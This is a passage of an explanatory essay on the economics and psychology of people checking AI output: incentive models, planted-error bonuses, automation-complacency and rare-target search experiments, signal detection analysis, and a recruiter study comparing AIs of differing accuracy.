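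Athey, Bryan and Gans reached a related conclusion five years before Bastani and Cachon, without using pay at all. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an organisation chooses whether an employee or an AI gets the final say. The AI finds the organisation's best option with probability *E*. The employee can also search, and she works because she wants her own favourite option adopted, which is worth a fraction *α* of the best one to the organisation. If the AI has the final say, her search matters only when the AI finds nothing. In the paper's worked case her effort is 1 − *E*, and the organisation's payoff, as a share of the best possible, is

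*E* + (1 − *E*)² × *α*

With *α* = 0.8, the organisation gets 0.80 with no AI and 0.69 with an AI that succeeds 37.5% of the time. It gets 0.80 again when the AI succeeds 75% of the time. In general, the organisation would prefer a weaker AI whenever *E* is below 1 − 1/(2*α*), and may prefer no AI at all when *E* is below 2 − 1/*α*. Athey and colleagues call an AI "unreliable" if the organisation deliberately keeps it from performing as well as it could. They also describe an "antagonistic" AI, which is biased towards options the employee dislikes so that she works harder to keep it from deciding.

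Neither is a general recommendation. The organisation always wants a better AI if the employee's goals differ enough from its own or if her effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality, and it would always take a perfect AI. The employee in this model backs up an AI that sometimes finds nothing, rather than checking for mistakes in answers that seem fine, so the model fits unnoticed errors less well than Bastani and Cachon's does. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* comes closer to a test. Its experiment on recruiters suggests that lower-quality AI may sometimes produce the best results from recruiter and AI together.

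Recent work on agency costs (what it costs an employer to motivate effort it can't see) adds a fourth response, redesigning the job. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models a careful worker who always succeeds and a careless one who succeeds with probability *q*. To make care worthwhile, the employer must pay at least the extra cost of being careful divided by 1 − *q*. If the careless worker hands in the AI's answer, 1 − *q* is the AI's error rate, *p*, so the minimum pay again follows the 1/*p* curve. The paper mostly models AI differently, as reducing the effort needed for passable work more than for excellent work, but the effect on incentives is similar. Some firms then stop paying for judgement and offer narrow, low-paid jobs. This can leave both the firm and its workers worse off than before AI, since a firm often can't stop its staff from quietly using a chatbot.

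Workers may gain where firms keep paying for effort. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find that better AI can raise the rents of people who work on investment projects, because a project is then more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks.

These results depend on hidden effort. In the model in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026), a worker divides limited time among projects. If she judges the AI accurately, a better AI raises joint output because she spends the time she saves on more projects. Joint output falls, over a certain range, only if she overrates the AI.

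### Fines, conscience and predictable errors

The reward in the first table grows so large because pay cannot fall below zero. A checker's effort depends only on the gap between her pay for a correct output and her pay for a wrong one, and the employer can create that gap for less money with a fine. At a 1% error rate, the employer could pay her 0.375 for each correct output and charge her 49.625 for each wrong one. The gap is 50, so she chooses half effort, and her expected pay is 0.125, which exactly covers the cost of her effort. With the fine adjusted to the error rate, the scheme always costs 0.125 per output.

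But the fine still grows like 1/*p*. At a 0.1% error rate it is about 500, and a single slip wipes out a worker's earnings from more than 1,300 correct outputs. Many workers could not pay that. The variance of their pay also grows like 1/*p*, so a cautious worker would want more extra money for the risk as errors become rarer, and the paradox partly returns. The closest most employers can come to such a fine is dismissal, and a dismissed worker loses no more than the job is worth to her.

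A good salary helps because, in Fahn and colleagues' model, the employer pays whichever is higher, the wage that makes care worthwhile or the wage needed to attract the worker. If the employer has to pay a checker 60 per output anyway, it can make 50 of that conditional on a correct result at no extra cost. The paradox should therefore affect a well-paid lawyer later than a poorly paid data labeller, but if *p* is small enough, it affects both.

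Courts can impose something like a fine when errors harm outsiders. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, find that making the AI's user fully liable is best if she judges the AI correctly. If she overestimates it, shifting some liability to the manufacturer can be better, partly because she may then use her own judgement more.

The theorems also assume that people work only for money. Many checkers also care about doing the job well, but whether this keeps them attentive depends on what they care about. If a checker takes satisfaction in each error she catches, her motivation fades as errors become rare, just as the reward does. In the model, if catching an error is worth *v* to her, her effort is *p*(*W* + *v*). A checker who would feel ashamed to sign something she had not read has a motive that doesn't depend on *p*, so her effort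 need not collapse. Bastani and Cachon, however, warn managers that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails.

Conscience may also fail to maintain effort across a profession, because AI can change who takes the work. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models scientists who can decline a peer review request, accept and do the review themselves, or accept and let an AI do most of it. When AI is weak, only conscientious scientists accept, and they all do the work themselves. Once AI is capable enough and the risk of detection is low, less conscientious scientists accept too, because letting AI do most of the review is now better for them than declining. Editors find more reviewers, but the average reviewer puts in less effort.

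Paying people to check an AI's work costs far less when its errors are predictable. Suppose an AI is wrong 1% of the time, and all its errors fall in a tenth of its outputs that everyone can identify beforehand. The error rate in that tenth is 10%, so a reward of 5 is enough to get half effort. Spread over all outputs, the expected pay is 0.475 each, about a hundredth of what it costs when the errors could be anywhere. Bastani and Cachon suggest that organisations therefore benefit from AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon calls knowing when to let AI take a task a "third skill", alongside reviewing its output and fixing it.

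*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, and that the best policy was to automate the confident cases and send people the uncertain ones. This works to the extent that the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy. Nobody is paid to check the automated cases, so any confident errors go through unreviewed.

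### Paying people to catch planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose to stop relying on the AI's own mistakes to motivate the checker. The employer puts a known error into a random fraction *ρ* (rho) of the outputs and pays a bonus *b* for each one she catches. She can't tell which outputs these are until she has checked them, so she has to choose her effort beforehand. In the simple model, a little more effort raises her expected bonus at the rate *ρb*, and she chooses

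*e* = *ρb*

Her effort no longer depends on the AI's error rate. If the employer plants errors in 5% of outputs and pays a bonus of 10 for each one she catches, she makes half effort whether the AI is wrong 10% of the time or 0.1%, and she catches half of the planted errors and half of the real ones. Her expected bonus is 0.25 per output. In the example with a loss of 5,000 per error, a bonus of 20 would buy full effort for 1 per output at all three error rates, not counting the cost of making the planted errors. The employer would then have no reason to turn down the better AI.

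Planted errors add to the cost because somebody has to produce them and know the right answers, and the checker spends time on one fake in every twenty outputs. When the real error rate is 0.1%, she meets about fifty planted errors for every real one. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on survey data, where it cut the budget for an equally precise estimate by about 80%. However, they simulated the annotators, who responded to bonuses as the model assumes, so the result supports the statistical method but doesn't show how real people would respond.

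The scheme depends on the checker not recognising planted errors. Suppose she can spot half of them at a glance and collect those bonuses with almost no work. Only about 2.6% of the remaining outputs contain a planted error, so her effort on them falls from 0.5 to about 0.26, as does her catch rate for real errors. Her catch rate for planted errors rises from 50% to about 63%, so the employer would see her improving while she missed nearly three quarters of the real errors. If she could recognise every planted error, she would have no financial reason to check anything else.

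Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that the AI made in the past and people corrected. Because these are real errors, spotting one should take the same work as spotting a new one. But the stock goes out of date as the AI improves, since a new model may no longer make the same mistakes. The employer can instead alter the AI's current output, which provides as many errors as it wants but requires care to make them plausible. If checkers can sometimes recognize the planted errors, the incentive is weaker but does not disappear. In a further simulation, the annotators put the chance of a planted error at 80% of its true value, and the scheme still beat the alternatives. Field trials are needed to show how well real checkers can tell planted errors from new ones.

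## Laboratory studies of people watching for rare failures

A good bonus scheme can make a checker want to find errors. Psychologists have studied whether motivated people then find them, in two largely separate lines of research. In one, people supervise an automated system and have to notice when it fails. In the other, they search images for targets that seldom appear. Researchers in both usually report the miss rate rather than the number of misses. The rate can rise while the number falls, so readers often have to calculate the number from the reported figures.

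### Watching a machine that seldom fails

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. In two experiments, 40 people worked on a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand, while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunctions it missed. The routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed constant for some participants, at either 87.5% or about 56%, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

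After about 20 minutes, people using automation of constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, while those using automation of variable reliability caught about four fifths. When participants only had to watch for malfunctions, they detected them very efficiently, regardless of the automation's reliability.

This work mainly compares constant with changing reliability, though people often cite it as proof that reliable automation breeds inattention. The high-reliability routine missed two of every 16 malfunctions, and the low-reliability routine missed seven. A participant who never checked for the high-reliability routine's misses would have let two malfunctions through. With the low-reliability routine, she would have had to catch more than five of the seven misses to do better.

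The better routine would also have caught more malfunctions with nobody watching it than an unaided person did. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, report that participants who did the monitoring by hand caught just over 70% of malfunctions, so they missed four or five in 16.

Later experiments mostly agree that detection falls as reliability rises. Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 non-pilots 30 or 60 minutes of training, then tested them and found more complacency when reliability was high and constant. Merritt and colleagues describe an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. Some of the loss therefore comes from having automation at all. They also describe two attempts to remove complacency by moving the automated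 display to the centre of the screen. Both failed, which suggests that people can look at a display without paying attention to it.

In an early experiment for the US aviation regulator, the FAA, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) asked people to monitor simulated air traffic for possible conflicts, with or without a computer aid that occasionally failed to point one out. The results did not show that people with the aid were less alert or detected possible conflicts less efficiently, though the researchers had expected both.

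### Systems that fail once

A routine that misses one malfunction in eight is far less reliable than anything an airline would install. To study people using realistically reliable systems, researchers have to make failures so rare that each participant sees only one or two.

In a 1996 study, Molloy and Parasuraman had participants monitor automation that failed once. When participants also had other tasks, only about half noticed the failure, and fewer noticed when it came late in the session.

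In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) ran two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. They also tested whether participants would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability "severely impaired" monitoring, which also got worse as people gained experience with the system and when the displays were more demanding. In his dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, Bailey (2004) reported that people who trusted the automation more, and felt more confident in it, monitored it less well overall.

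These results are the best laboratory evidence that higher reliability lowers the share of failures people catch, but much weaker evidence that it raises the number they miss. If reliability goes from 90% to 99%, failures become a tenth as common, so misses can increase only if people missed fewer than one failure in ten at 90%. People with several tasks usually miss far more than that.

Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021) tested automation closer to perfect accuracy in *Near-Perfect Automation*. Their 73 participants spent 40 minutes supervising three automated search feeds that made two mistakes in total, overlooking one target and raising one false alarm. Only 34% of participants caught the overlooked target, while 67% caught the false alarm. This seems natural, because a false alarm draws attention. The same difference probably applies to AI output. A reader can question a claim that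 appears in a summary, but she can notice a missing one only if she knows or looks up what the summary should have contained.

Sibley and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted the automation. Trust fell among people who noticed a failure and rose among those who missed it, which is direct evidence of how false beliefs about an AI can last. But everyone watched the same near-perfect system, so we can't tell from this experiment how many failures people would have missed with a worse one.

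Single-failure experiments also measure people's worst performance, because people tend to respond most poorly to the first failure of a machine that has always worked, and better to later ones. Human factors researchers call this the first-failure effect. After the first failure, people know the machine can fail and have some idea of what a failure looks like.

*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026) describes a study in which drivers made repeated trips in a partially automated car that worked reliably until it failed at the end of the last trip. Nineteen of the 22 drivers broke the speed limit because they intervened only after passing the sign. Eight of those 19 came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two drivers hit an obstacle. Some attentive drivers would presumably also have reacted late to a sudden failure, so these figures do not isolate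 the effect of the car's earlier reliability.

A failure may not keep people cautious for long. In another driving experiment, *How Can I Trust You* (2025), trust in the automation fell after its first failure, but was already rising again ten seconds after a second failure ended. People may still watch more closely, though, even after they say they trust the system again.

Someone who uses AI every day soon experiences a first failure, so her long-run miss rate should be lower than the rates in single-failure experiments. However, each new kind of error can be another first failure, because correcting a hundred clumsy sentences teaches a user little about recognizing a fabricated legal citation.

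### Experiments where reliability made little difference

Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, asked 96 people to supervise three automated displays at once, which were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Participants missed the automation's oversights about two and a half times as often as its false alarms, and they did worse under a high workload. But their ability to catch failures hardly varied with reliability. If people miss the same share of failures on every display, they miss a sixth as many on the 95% reliable display as on the 70% reliable one.

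Eye tracking showed that the catch rate was so flat because participants spread their attention about equally over the three displays. Foroughi and colleagues call this system-wide trust, meaning that people form one attitude to the whole system instead of judging each part separately. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when the whole system improves, but it suggests that people who use one AI for several kinds of work will check all of it about equally, spending too much effort on the work it does well and too little on the work it does badly.

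*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018) reports a smaller experiment that varied the reliability of the whole system. On two days, 16 volunteers from a French aerospace laboratory watched an autopilot steer a drone around obstacles. The autopilot turned the wrong way in 27 of 67 encounters on one day and in only 5 on the other. About every two minutes, a second screen showed the volunteers a question about where their attention had been.

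Participants trusted the better autopilot more, rating it 3.8 out of 5 compared with 2.9 for the worse one, and found it less demanding to supervise. Yet their minds wandered to unrelated matters about as often with either autopilot. Time had a clearer effect, with unrelated thoughts rising from 30% of reports in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten across both conditions.

Participants caught an average of 23.4 of the worse autopilot's 27 errors (87%) and 4.6 of the better one's 5 (92%). (The paper swaps the labels on these two averages, which would have participants catching 23.4 errors when only 5 occurred.) They missed about 3.6 errors per session with the worse autopilot and 0.4 with the better one. Gouraud and colleagues did not design the experiment to compare detection, and an orange circle warned participants when the drone came too close to an obstacle, so the high catch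 rates may not mean much. But they don't suggest that the better autopilot made people miss a larger share of errors.

Experiments on automated advice have also had mixed results. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people accepted correct advice 93% of the time when the system was usually right and 88% of the time when it was less reliable. Reliability had no significant overall effect on how often they rejected wrong advice. But among people given the most information about the advice, those with the more reliable system rejected wrong advice less often.

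When an aid's accuracy is low, improving it helps the people who use it. Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined earlier experiments and found that people performed better as their aids became more reliable. They also found that an aid with a reliability below about 70% to 75% can leave people worse off than no aid, as cited in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Air traffic controllers likewise had trouble monitoring unreliable automation.

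In their first experiment, Zhang and colleagues had students sort shapes into two categories, either alone or with an aid that was right 82% or 50% of the time. The students responded more slowly with the 50% aid than with none. Zhang and colleagues analysed 32 students. They excluded four others whose accuracy on difficult shapes fell below half when the 82% aid was wrong, judging that these students had not engaged with the task. That rule may be sensible for a study of decision efficiency, but it removes the participants who relied on the aid most blindly, and researchers studying complacency would want to keep them.

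People sometimes underrate automation. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which the automation was right 75% of the time, but different groups were told that it was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. The groups told 60% and 75% underestimated its accuracy, while the group told 90% gave more accurate estimates. Exaggerating an aid's accuracy can therefore bring beliefs closer to the truth when people start out too sceptical, though it would be a poor policy to rely on.

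A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, often cited in this debate, is about how much of a job the machine does, not how reliably it does it. Across 18 experiments, a higher degree of automation helped people while it worked and hurt them more when it failed. A system that carries out a decision has a higher degree of automation than one that only recommends it, even if both make the same decisions with the same accuracy. The result therefore supports the part of Endsley's conundrum about autonomy, but doesn't directly support the part about reliability.

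### Rare targets in clocks, luggage and mammograms

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force worried that radar operators missed submarines late in their watches. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test for this. A pointer moved around a blank clock face in equal steps, one a second, and the watcher had to press a key on the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. In a two-hour watch, people missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on visual attention comes from Mackworth's work.

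The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect signals as they spend longer watching for them. Mackworth showed people the same number of double jumps in every half hour, so the decline came from time on the task and not from a change in how often signals appeared. A person who reviews AI output for two hours might miss more errors as the session goes on, even if the AI never improved.

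People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, a pattern called the prevalence effect. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in crowded images somewhat like X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

Two years later, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 young adults and let half of them correct their answers. The table shows prevalence multiplied by miss rate for both experiments.

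| Experiment | Images with a target | Miss rate | Targets missed per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | 50% | 7% | 35 |
| Wolfe and colleagues | 10% | 16% | 16 |
| Wolfe and colleagues | 1% | 30% | 3 |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 50% | 10% | 50 |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 10% | 19% | 19 |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 2% | 31% | 6 |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 50% | 4% | 20 |
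| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 2% | 10% | 2 |

In Wolfe's experiment, the miss rate more than quadrupled as targets went from common to rare, but the number of misses per trial fell by more than 90%. The most famous laboratory result about rare targets therefore doesn't show rarity causing more total misses. When targets appeared in 50% of trials, observers missed 7% of them, so 3.5% of all trials ended in a miss. If targets appear in fewer than 3.5% of trials, the share of trials ending in a miss must be lower than that, even if observers miss every target.

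The case more relevant to AI is when errors are already rare and become rarer still. Mitroff and Biggs studied this in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, using data from millions of searches in *Airport Scanner*, a phone game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 forbidden items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

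If an item appears in 1% of bags and players miss it 8% of the time, they miss it 0.8 times per 1,000 bags. They miss an item slightly more often, 1.1 times per 1,000 bags, if it appears in 0.15% of bags and they fail to spot it 73% of the time, even though it is almost seven times as rare.

Mitroff and Biggs found that detection followed the logarithm of an item's frequency. If we draw a logarithmic curve through these two points, misses rise at first as an item becomes rarer. They peak at 1.6 per 1,000 bags when the item appears in about 0.47% of bags, and return to 0.8 only when it appears in about 0.09%. Until it becomes that rare, the item would do more total harm than at the higher of the two original frequencies.

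This calculation probably exaggerates the effect because it applies each group's average catch rate to an item at the edge of the group. Players presumably found fewer than 92% of the items at the 1% mark and more than 27% of those near 0.15%. The items also differed in shape, and a player who misses a bomb in a phone game loses only points. Still, of the laboratory-style data, these come closest to showing that misses go up as targets become rarer.

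They also suggest that the frequency of each kind of target matters, not just the overall frequency of targets. Mitroff thinks players gave low priority to items that very rarely appeared. Users of an AI with a moderate overall error rate may therefore hardly ever catch some kinds of error.

Experts miss rare targets too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancers rare. Six radiologists later read only these 100 cases, so half the cases they saw had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the later session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

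This is the strongest evidence that neither expertise nor high stakes eliminates the effect. But part of the gap between the two readings may come from the setting rather than prevalence, because a radiologist in a special session knows she is in a study and has no other patients to attend to.

Some medical studies have found no prevalence effect. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology study from 2003 in which prevalence had no significant effect on accuracy. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices missed no more lesions when lesions were rare. One explanation the paper gives is that the task was fairly easy and people made few errors overall.

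### Reluctance to report an error and inability to see it

A person can miss a rare target because she cannot tell it from everything else, or because she has some suspicion but still answers "no". Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, separates these two causes.

Suppose each item gives the checker some amount of suspicion. Items without a target produce amounts that follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Items with a target produce amounts with the same spread but a higher average, *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"). She reports a target whenever her suspicion exceeds a criterion, *c*. Writing Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

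miss rate = Φ(*c* − *d′*)

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(*c*)

Here *d′* is her sensitivity, which measures how well she can tell the two kinds of item apart. If she raises her criterion, she misses more targets but also makes fewer false alarms. If her sensitivity falls while her criterion stays the same, she misses more targets without making fewer false alarms.

Fleck and Mitroff report enough to calculate both for the people who could not correct their answers.

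| Images with a target | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Criterion *c* | Sensitivity *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 2.46 | 3.74 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 2.85 | 3.73 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.24 | 3.73 |

Sensitivity stays almost the same, so on this analysis the whole rise in misses comes from a higher criterion. The sensitivity values are this close partly by luck, because they come from only ten people and the false-alarm rates represent only about seven, four and six false alarms. But other experiments also suggest a higher criterion. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes a general finding that hits and false alarms both fall when targets become rare.

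At 2% prevalence, 1,000 images contain 20 targets. With the criterion they used at 50% prevalence, people would have missed 2 of them and raised about 7 false alarms. With the higher criterion, they missed about 6 and raised fewer than one. They accepted 4.2 more misses to avoid 6.3 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss does less than one and a half times as much harm as a false alarm. It would not be worthwhile in code review, where wrongly flagging a line wastes a few minutes but missing a security hole can lose a company's data.

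If people had kept their original criterion and lost sensitivity instead, the same 31% miss rate would have required *d′* to fall to about 2.95. They would then have missed 6 targets and still raised 7 false alarms. The distinction matters for remedies because higher penalties for misses, or reminders that errors remain, can lower a person's criterion but do not help her tell good outputs from bad ones.

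It is rational to raise the criterion somewhat when errors are rare, because a given amount of suspicion is then more likely to be a false alarm. If the criterion people used at 50% prevalence reflects how much they minded misses and false alarms, the best criterion at 2% would have led them to miss about 40% of targets. They actually missed 31%, so by that standard they raised their criterion too little.

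Participants weighed the two kinds of error poorly to begin with. At 50% prevalence, their criterion made sense only if a false alarm was about nine times as bad as a miss, even though Fleck and Mitroff had told them it was imperative to miss no tools.

People searching an image must also decide how long to keep looking. When targets are rare, they give up sooner, and eye-tracking experiments show that they look at fewer objects per image. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) summarises the standard account as a more conservative criterion combined with a lower quitting threshold. In terms of Lijo's model, a person who quits early spends fewer minutes on the check, while someone who looks at everything but is more inclined to answer "no" spends the full time and finds fewer targets.

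Cox contrasts this with an opposite effect, prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen their idea of a target as clear examples become scarce. In experiments, people who had to pick out blue dots began to call purple dots blue once blue dots were rare. A reviewer of AI output might similarly start to flag matters of taste when real mistakes become hard to find. Cox also examines the role of feedback in these effects. Most reviewers of AI output lack such feedback.

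### Slips of the finger

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that people had overlooked the rare targets. Their participants searched 1,400 images in about 80 minutes, averaging less than three seconds each, and pressed one key for "tool" and another for "no tool". When only 2% of images contain a tool, someone used to pressing "no tool" may press it again before they can stop themselves, even after seeing a tool. Half of the participants could press Escape during the next image to reverse their last answer.

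The results appear to support them. Of the corrections people made with the Escape key, 94% were to misses. At 2% prevalence, these corrections reduced the share of targets missed from 27% to 10%. Even participants who could not correct themselves slowed down after missing a rare target, so they seem to have known about the mistake although nobody had told them.

In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, even after people corrected their mistakes, the miss rate rose from 4% at 50% prevalence to 10% at 2%. The increase was not statistically significant, but with ten people who each saw 20 of the rarest targets, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Fleck and Mitroff's conclusion that prevalence does not affect errors when people can correct themselves is therefore too strong.

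Later work weakened the case further. Wolfe and colleagues gave people "speeding tickets" for answering too fast. People slowed down, but their miss rates stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff replied that the penalty might have distracted people, or taught them to wait before searching. In 2009 Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe let people correct their answers in a harder search through simulated luggage X-rays, and people still missed rare targets more often than common ones.

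*Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015) removed the motor habit of answering "no" by including a target in half of all trials. Participants looked for two kinds of target, one common and one rare, and still missed the rare kind more often. The effect persisted when images appeared in a rapid sequence that participants could not end early. Some participants looked directly at a rare target and failed to detect it.

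*Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) reaches a related conclusion for searches in which the display keeps changing. It attributes the effect to people needing more evidence before an item registers as a target, not to their stopping the search sooner. Slips probably explain a good share of the misses in fast, repetitive searches, but not the whole effect.

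Signal detection figures alone cannot settle this dispute, because a person who presses "no" by habit produces fewer hits and fewer false alarms, just as a person with a higher criterion does. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter has to let people take back their answers.

### From images to text and code

Approving an AI agent's actions is probably the closest match to these experiments. A user who clicks "approve" every few seconds, and almost never has reason to refuse, is much like Fleck and Mitroff's participants. She may notice a dangerous command just after approving it. A short delay or an undo button would help with such slips, but not with errors missed by somebody reading a contract, who already has plenty of time before signing. Fleck and Mitroff make a similar point about radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and read fewer than 100 images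 a day.

Mackworth's clock is a poorer match for most review work. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that people in vigilance experiments look for fleeting signals, while a screening image stays in view until the viewer moves on. A draft report also stays on the screen, so the reader can reread it. The vigilance decrement should matter more to someone supervising an agent as it works.

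A tool in a picture is also easy to recognise once seen. A false figure in a report looks just like a true one, and a checker may have to open the source to tell them apart. If she doesn't, her sensitivity will be much lower than 3.73, and rarity raises the miss rate more when sensitivity is low. A checker who sets her criterion to make as few mistakes as possible, counting misses and false alarms equally, misses 3% of errors when half of all items are wrong and 10% when a tenth are, if her sensitivity is 3.73. If it is 1.5, she misses 23% and 76%. The number of errors she misses per 1,000 items still falls, from 113 to 76, because there are fewer errors to miss.

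Most participants were novices who risked nothing. Fleck and Mitroff paid theirs $15 or gave them course credit. Higher stakes might improve detection, and *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people did better on rare targets when rewards differed between targets. But prevalence still affected performance more than reward did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the low-prevalence effect in radiologists, airport screeners, and drivers watching for road hazards. It probably affects programmers and lawyers too.

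The complacency experiments depend heavily on competing tasks, which makes them less informative about a dedicated reviewer but more relevant to ordinary users, who often use AI so that they can do something else at the same time. Moray's objection also applies here, since participants may have been right to look less often at the task that rarely required their intervention.

The experimenters also changed only how often the targets appeared, so they did not measure what happens when a new AI model's errors are both rarer and harder to spot.

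It is also unclear what counts as one item in a document. If an AI gets 1% of its claims wrong and a report contains 200 claims, errors are rare among individual claims, but about 87% of such reports contain at least one if the errors are independent. A reader who thinks about single claims may feel that checking is hopeless, while one who thinks about whole reports should expect to find an error in most of them. Laboratory searches use one image and one answer, so they offer little evidence about which of these rates determines how carefully people read.

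## Experiments in which people check AI output

In many experiments, people now work with an AI's answers instead of watching dials or searching images. Few of these experiments test whether people check an AI's answers less when it is more accurate, because that requires varying the AI's accuracy between participants. Most use a single AI and vary how it presents its answers.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists 18 studies of people who used AI for a task. All 18 examined whether people relied on the AI, but only six examined whether they verified what it told them. A study that records only reliance can show that a user accepted a wrong answer, but not whether the user checked it and missed the error or never checked it.

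### Recruiters with a better or worse AI

In the best-known direct test, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters and asked each to decide which of 44 applicants to interview for a software job, based only on their mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. One group had no AI. The others saw recommendations from an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and he told them roughly how accurate their AI was. They all practised on 12 applications with feedback, then judged 32 without it. He paid them their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

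The table adds his estimate of each AI's effect to the average for recruiters without AI.

| AI's recommendations | Recruiters followed them | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 72.3% |
| Right 75% of the time | 53% | 30 | 75.4% |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 19 | 74.4% |
| Always right | 85% | 19 | 84.8% |

The clearest result was that recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent about 60% longer on each application than those with the 85% accurate AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But recruiters with the 85% accurate AI took about as long as those with no AI, so the result is better described as the worse AI increasing effort than as the better AI reducing it. The recruiters who spent longer did not open significantly more of each application.

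The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. Recruiters using the 75% AI made one more correct decision in a hundred than those using the 85% AI, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time if the two AIs had the same effect. Dell'Acqua also scored decisions on a ten-point scale that accounted for recruiters' confidence. Recruiters using the 75% AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference on the border of statistical significance. His conclusion that people were less accurate with the better AI is based mainly on this score.

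Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a passage from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which says that recruiters in the study who had high-quality AI made worse decisions even than recruiters with no AI. In fact they did slightly better, though the difference was not significant. Collins concludes from the same figures that an employer would have got the best decisions by removing the recruiters. The 85% AI's recommendations would have been right 85% of the time if left unchanged, and the recruiters' interventions lowered that to 74%.

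Collins also doubts that the AI's accuracy caused the difference in effort. Dell'Acqua told one group that their AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and told the other that theirs had performed "well" and made "some". Recruiters may have reacted to this wording. They would have learned little about the real difference from practice, since they saw only eight recommendations with feedback, of which the better AI would get about seven right and the worse one six. Collins suspects that the accuracy result would not replicate, but is more optimistic about the time result.

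Dell'Acqua does not report what share of the AI's errors recruiters caught, but one can work it out. A decision is correct if the recruiter follows right advice or overrides wrong advice, so

share of decisions that override an AI error = (accuracy − follow rate + AI's error rate) / 2

By this formula, recruiters using the 85% AI caught an error in 7.75% of decisions, about half of the 15% that the AI got wrong. The same formula gives a catch rate of about 95% for the 75% AI, which would mean that the number of AI errors recruiters followed rose from about 1 to 7 per 100 applicants when the AI improved. The 95% figure is hard to believe, because recruiters judged only 72% of applicants correctly on their own. Recruiters also followed the 75% AI on only 53% of applicants, whereas an AI and a recruiter who were each right 75% of the time, and whose mistakes were unrelated, would agree on about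 63%. The published averages may not fit together well enough to support the calculation for the weaker AI.

Dell'Acqua's theory predicts a bigger loss than he found, possibly because it assumes that a person who makes an effort always reaches the right decision. Under that assumption, any laziness that a better AI encourages does significant harm. His recruiters were wrong more than a quarter of the time when they worked alone, so their extra effort helped much less.

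### Lie detection and diagrams

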